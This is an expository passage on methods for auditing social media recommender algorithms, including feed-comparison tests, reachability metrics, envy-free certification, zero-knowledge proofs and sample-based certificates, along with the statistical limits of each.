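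Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, replaced the second user with a baseline feed for the same user, such as posts drawn at random from the accounts they follow. This way, lawmakers don't have to decide which content is acceptable. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of users, real or invented.
2. For each user, the platform supplies a ranked feed and a baseline feed, each with m items.
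3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so that the analysis doesn't depend on which is which.
4. The auditor fits a statistical model to each feed. In the simplest case, the model has one number θ, such as the share of political posts.
5. The platform fails if the two estimates are too far apart for any user.

With one number per feed, "too far apart" means

(θ₁ − θ₂)² × I > (2 / m) × c

Here I measures how much a single item reveals about θ. When θ is a share, I = 1 / (θ(1 − θ)). The auditor calculates it from each feed in turn, and the platform fails if either result exceeds the threshold. The constant c depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and is 3.84 for a risk of 5 percent.

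Suppose political posts make up 30 percent of a baseline feed and 40 percent of a ranked feed, and each feed has 100 posts. The larger of the two results is 0.1² / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.048, which is below the threshold of 0.077, so the platform passes. With 1,000 posts in each feed, the threshold falls to 0.0077 and the same difference fails. The permitted difference therefore shrinks as the feeds get longer, from about 13 percentage points with 100 posts to about 4 with 1,000.

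If both feeds are long and come from the same source, the risk of wrongly failing the platform is at most the level the auditor chose. The risks add up across users, so an auditor who tests 50 users and accepts a total risk of 5 percent has to set the level at 0.1 percent for each user.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations. If the true shares are 30 and 40 percent and the auditor collects 100 posts from each feed, the platform will pass about two times in three. So a pass is weak evidence that the feeds are similar, even though a fail is good evidence that they differ. To certify similarity, the auditor would have to set a tolerable difference in advance and show that the true difference is smaller. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this takes about 1,440 posts per feed if the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing the platform and wants an 80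 percent chance of passing one whose feeds are identical.

Cen and colleagues argue that passing the test also protects users' decisions. A ranker can influence decisions only through the posts it shows, so if two feeds are indistinguishable, so are the decisions that follow from them. The reasoning is sound, but it covers only what the auditor's model measures. For example, a model that measures the share of political posts would miss a feed whose political posts were much angrier. The test also assumes a reader who believes whatever the feed suggests, whom Cen and Shah call the "most gullible user". *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) objects that such a reader may be unrealistic and cause too many false alarms.

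A bigger problem for detecting exposure loops is that the baseline can change too. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, new follows made on X's algorithmic feed also changed people's chronological feeds. If conservative posts rise together from 15 to 24 percent of both feeds, the test will find no difference at any point.

The two-user version could test for a feedback loop more directly. The auditor would write one history that ends after the first round of a simulated user's reactions and another that ends after the twentieth, then compare the resulting feeds. But the platform would have to run its ranker on any history the auditor submitted. Cen and colleagues call this black-box access, though an outsider with sock puppets has far less.

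### Whether users can change their own feeds

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, proposed measuring how much control people have over their recommendations. Reachability is the highest probability of receiving a particular item that a user can achieve by changing a limited part of their own history. If a job seeker who wants to change industry never gets suitable vacancies, however they change their searches and profile, those vacancies are unreachable. A user's recommendations are unstable if they change a lot when a few other users behave differently.

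Low reachability would be evidence of a loop that users can't escape through their own behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways out of a topic on TikTok, whereas reachability covers the best possible way out, including ones an auditor wouldn't think to try.

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extended both measures to several rounds of recommendations. They define reachability over the next k rounds as

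maximum, over all ways of reacting, of P(the ranker recommends item j after k rounds)

In a backward-looking version of the test, the auditor keeps the items a user actually received, changes only the user's ratings, and recalculates today's recommendations. If a user's feed is full of cat videos but lower ratings would have made it more varied, the user had some control over the narrowing.

To find the best way of reacting without seeing the ranker's code, the auditor describes a rule for reacting as a list of numbers, w. The auditor then nudges the list slightly in a random direction z, and by the same amount in the opposite direction, and checks how the probability of the item changes:

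slope ≈ [P(item j, using w + εz) − P(item j, using w − εz)] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the nudge. The auditor moves w in the direction that raises the probability and repeats the process.

Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on about a million MovieLens ratings, given by 6,040 people to 3,706 films. For reachability, a black-box search found ways to make a film more likely to be recommended, but it did less well than a search with full access to the model. For stability, the two searches produced the same result. When users could change five ratings instead of one, they gained more control over their own recommendations and more influence over other people's.

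For most pairs of users, the effect of one person's ratings on the other's recommendations was close to either 0 or 1, where 1 is a complete change. Very active users had more influence, averaging 0.30 against 0.19 for moderately active ones. A conventional ranker gave users more control over their own recommendations than a neural network that processed ratings in order, but also left them more exposed to other people's behaviour.

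When the ranker nearly always chose the highest-scoring films, users could make some films about 1,000 times more likely to be recommended. When it chose more randomly, most gains were small. This contradicts Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that randomness increases reachability. The ratio can also mislead, because a film whose chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand will still almost never appear. An auditor should report the final probability as well.

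On a live platform, an outsider can't read these probabilities and has to estimate them from what accounts receive. To tell a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, an auditor would need about 23,500 accounts in each of two groups that differ by a single nudge, assuming a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The search over five future rounds adjusts 5 × 3,706 = 18,530 numbers, so it is practical only if the platform answers queries directly. The experiments also held the model's description of each film fixed while a user's ratings changed, so they left out most of the slow loop.

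High reachability doesn't rule out an exposure loop. A ranker that reacts strongly to every click is easy to steer away from a topic, but it can also fill a feed with that topic quickly. Reachability also describes the best possible strategy, which most users may never find. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead.

### Whether users would prefer somebody else's feed

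*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes a certificate based on real people's reactions. A recommender is "envy-free" if no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. During the audit, the platform sometimes shows a user what it would have recommended to someone else and records the reaction. An algorithm chooses these comparisons and limits how much the audit can worsen the user's experience. It eventually reports either envy or no envy beyond a set tolerance, with a level of confidence that the auditor chooses in advance.

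Unlike the test of Cen and colleagues, this method controls the error rate for both results. If the auditor accepts a small share of exceptions, the number of comparisons also doesn't grow with the number of users. But the platform has to let the auditor alter real feeds, and the ranker and people's tastes must stay roughly constant during the audit.

The certificate measures what people prefer at the time of the audit, so it can't detect whether their preferences shifted earlier. Someone who developed a taste for extreme dieting videos because of the ranker may well prefer their own feed to anyone else's. A ranker that had shifted all its users' tastes towards their own feeds would easily pass the audit.

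### Proving which program ran

Companies often refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret or could expose private data. Cryptography can let outsiders check the model's calculations anyway. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's trained weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later swap them without being detected. The company can then issue a zero-knowledge proof, a small file that lets anyone check, without seeing the weights, that a calculation used the committed ones.

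Kang (2023), in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, proposed that Twitter, which had just published its ranking code without the trained weights, commit to one version of its ranking model. Twitter could then prove that this model had produced a particular score for a particular user and tweet. In September 2023, Kang wrote that verifying Twitter's model took six hours, which was too slow in practice, and introduced a new system to speed this up.

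The proposal focused on the ranking model, but a feed also depends on the search for candidates and on filters. If Twitter had removed a tweet before the ranking stage, the proofs for the remaining tweets would still have been valid.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to training. The company commits to its training data, proves that it trained the model on that data, and commits to the resulting weights. An auditor can then send any calculation, such as a check of whether the ranker places a given item unusually low. The company runs it and publishes the answer with a proof.

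The researchers tested this on a small recommender trained on 900,188 MovieLens ratings and estimated the cost of the computing:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate an item's rank to within 5 percentage points (600 samples) | $0.42 |
| Estimate an item's rank to within 1 percentage point (14,979 samples) | $10.59 |
| Train the model twice, with one change, and compare the results | $8,456 |

The sample sizes follow from a standard formula:

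n = ln(2 / δ) / (2 × margin²)

Here δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than the margin. Both sample sizes correspond to a δ of 10 percent, so the first two audits provide 90 percent confidence.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large US company pays for an average financial audit, but their recommender was tiny. Proving one round of training cost about half a cent per rating. At that rate, proving training on the 80 billion signals that YouTube says it learns from every day would cost roughly $375 million a day, if each signal were a training example. YouTube's model is presumably much larger, so the cost per example would probably be higher.

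Proofs about a finished model require less computation. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports that researchers there can prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in 15 minutes. If each of a ranker's scores took as long to prove, 600 scores would need 150 hours of computing, which is feasible for an occasional audit but not for every feed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge audits for on-demand checks and sampling for high-volume streams. Where everyone trusts the hardware, it recommends secure hardware that can attest to which program it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still considers proofs too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

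The method has other limits. It reveals the model's architecture, and it can't show whether someone tampered with the training data before the company committed to it. A company could also commit to one model and serve another, so users would need proofs for their own feeds as well. If the company published a list of all the models it had committed to, a hidden test group served by an unlisted model could be detected, because its members' feeds would have no valid proof.

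A cryptographic proof can establish which program ran, but not how it affects people. An auditor could ask the company to simulate an account that reacts to recommendations by a fixed rule for 50 rounds, and to prove what share of the feed one topic reached. This would be strong evidence of how the ranker contributes to an exposure loop. It couldn't show whether a real person's tastes would have changed, because neither the weights nor the training data record what that person would have wanted under a different ranker.

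### What no number of tests can detect

Imagine two rankers that treat every account an auditor can build in exactly the same way. One is harmless. The other fills the feeds of people with more than three years of history with a single topic. An auditor who runs accounts for a few weeks will get the same range of results from both, even if the accounts behave cleverly and each test builds on the last. For any rule the auditor uses to reach a verdict,

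P(pass | harmless ranker) = P(pass | harmful ranker)

An auditor who passes the harmless ranker 95 percent of the time will pass the harmful one just as often. Running a million more accounts wouldn't help, because both rankers would show each account the same feed.

There are too many possible histories to test them all, as Morosini and colleagues point out. With the 15 actions that X's model predicts, and one action per post, a user could react to the same 20 posts in about 3 × 10²³ ways. A sample could still describe these histories if each had some chance of being included, just as pollsters describe millions of voters from a sample of a thousand. But a sample of new accounts leaves out every account with years of history, and this exclusion is the obstacle, rather than the number of histories.

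A ranker has far more data on long-standing users than on new ones, so it may treat the two groups differently even if nobody planned it and the platform is hiding nothing.

Auditors can partly solve the problem by recruiting long-standing users, as researchers did with browser extensions, but they can't randomise those users' histories. They could also extrapolate from accounts that are one, two and four weeks old, but the certificate would then depend on the assumption that a ranker's behaviour changes gradually as a history grows. A platform could remove the problem by letting auditors submit long histories directly.

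The same argument applies if a platform recognises auditors and answers them differently. Computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason but blames their clothes. They showed that one person can't expose the lie from a single explanation, but several people who compare answers may find contradictions. Later theoretical work suggests that when a platform's model is flexible enough, carefully chosen queries offer no guaranteed advantage over random ones. Auditors therefore need evidence from accounts the platform can't link to them, such as feeds donated by ordinary users.

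### A certificate based on 300 trials

Within these limits, an outsider can still sign something precise. Here is a hypothetical example:

> In September 2026, we ran 300 new accounts for four weeks. We drew their topics, stated ages and cities at random from the attached list, and each account reacted to videos by a fixed rule. We counted a loop if the chosen topic's share of the feed was more than 10 percentage points higher in week four than in week two. We found none. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 percent of such accounts would have shown a loop.

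The 1 percent comes from asking how common loops could be and still have a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 300 independent trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99 percent

This bound is sensitive to what happens during the audit.

| Result of 300 trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| No loops, all trials independent | 1.0% |
| One loop, all trials independent | 1.6% |
| No loops, but the method detects only 60% of real ones | 1.7% |
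| No loops, but the accounts share 30 phones, and those on the same phone always get the same result | 9.5% |

Accounts that drop out can matter more than any of these. If an auditor starts 400 accounts and the platform bans 100 of them, the certificate covers only accounts like the 300 that remain. If all 100 banned accounts would have shown a loop, the true rate among the original 400 would be at least 25 percent.

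Even a valid bound of 1 percent would allow up to 1.5 million affected people on a platform with 150 million users. The certificate doesn't extend to the platform's users, however, because most of them don't have new accounts or react by a fixed rule. It also doesn't cover October if the company retrains its ranker at the end of September.

The certificate also covers only loops that fit the audit's definition. A feed that reached 90 percent dieting videos in the first week and stayed there wouldn't count, because the share didn't rise between weeks two and four. Neither would a feed that moved from healthy recipes to extreme fasting while the overall share of dieting videos stayed constant. The auditor should publish the definition before the trials begin, since anyone who can choose it afterwards can probably find one that no feed meets.
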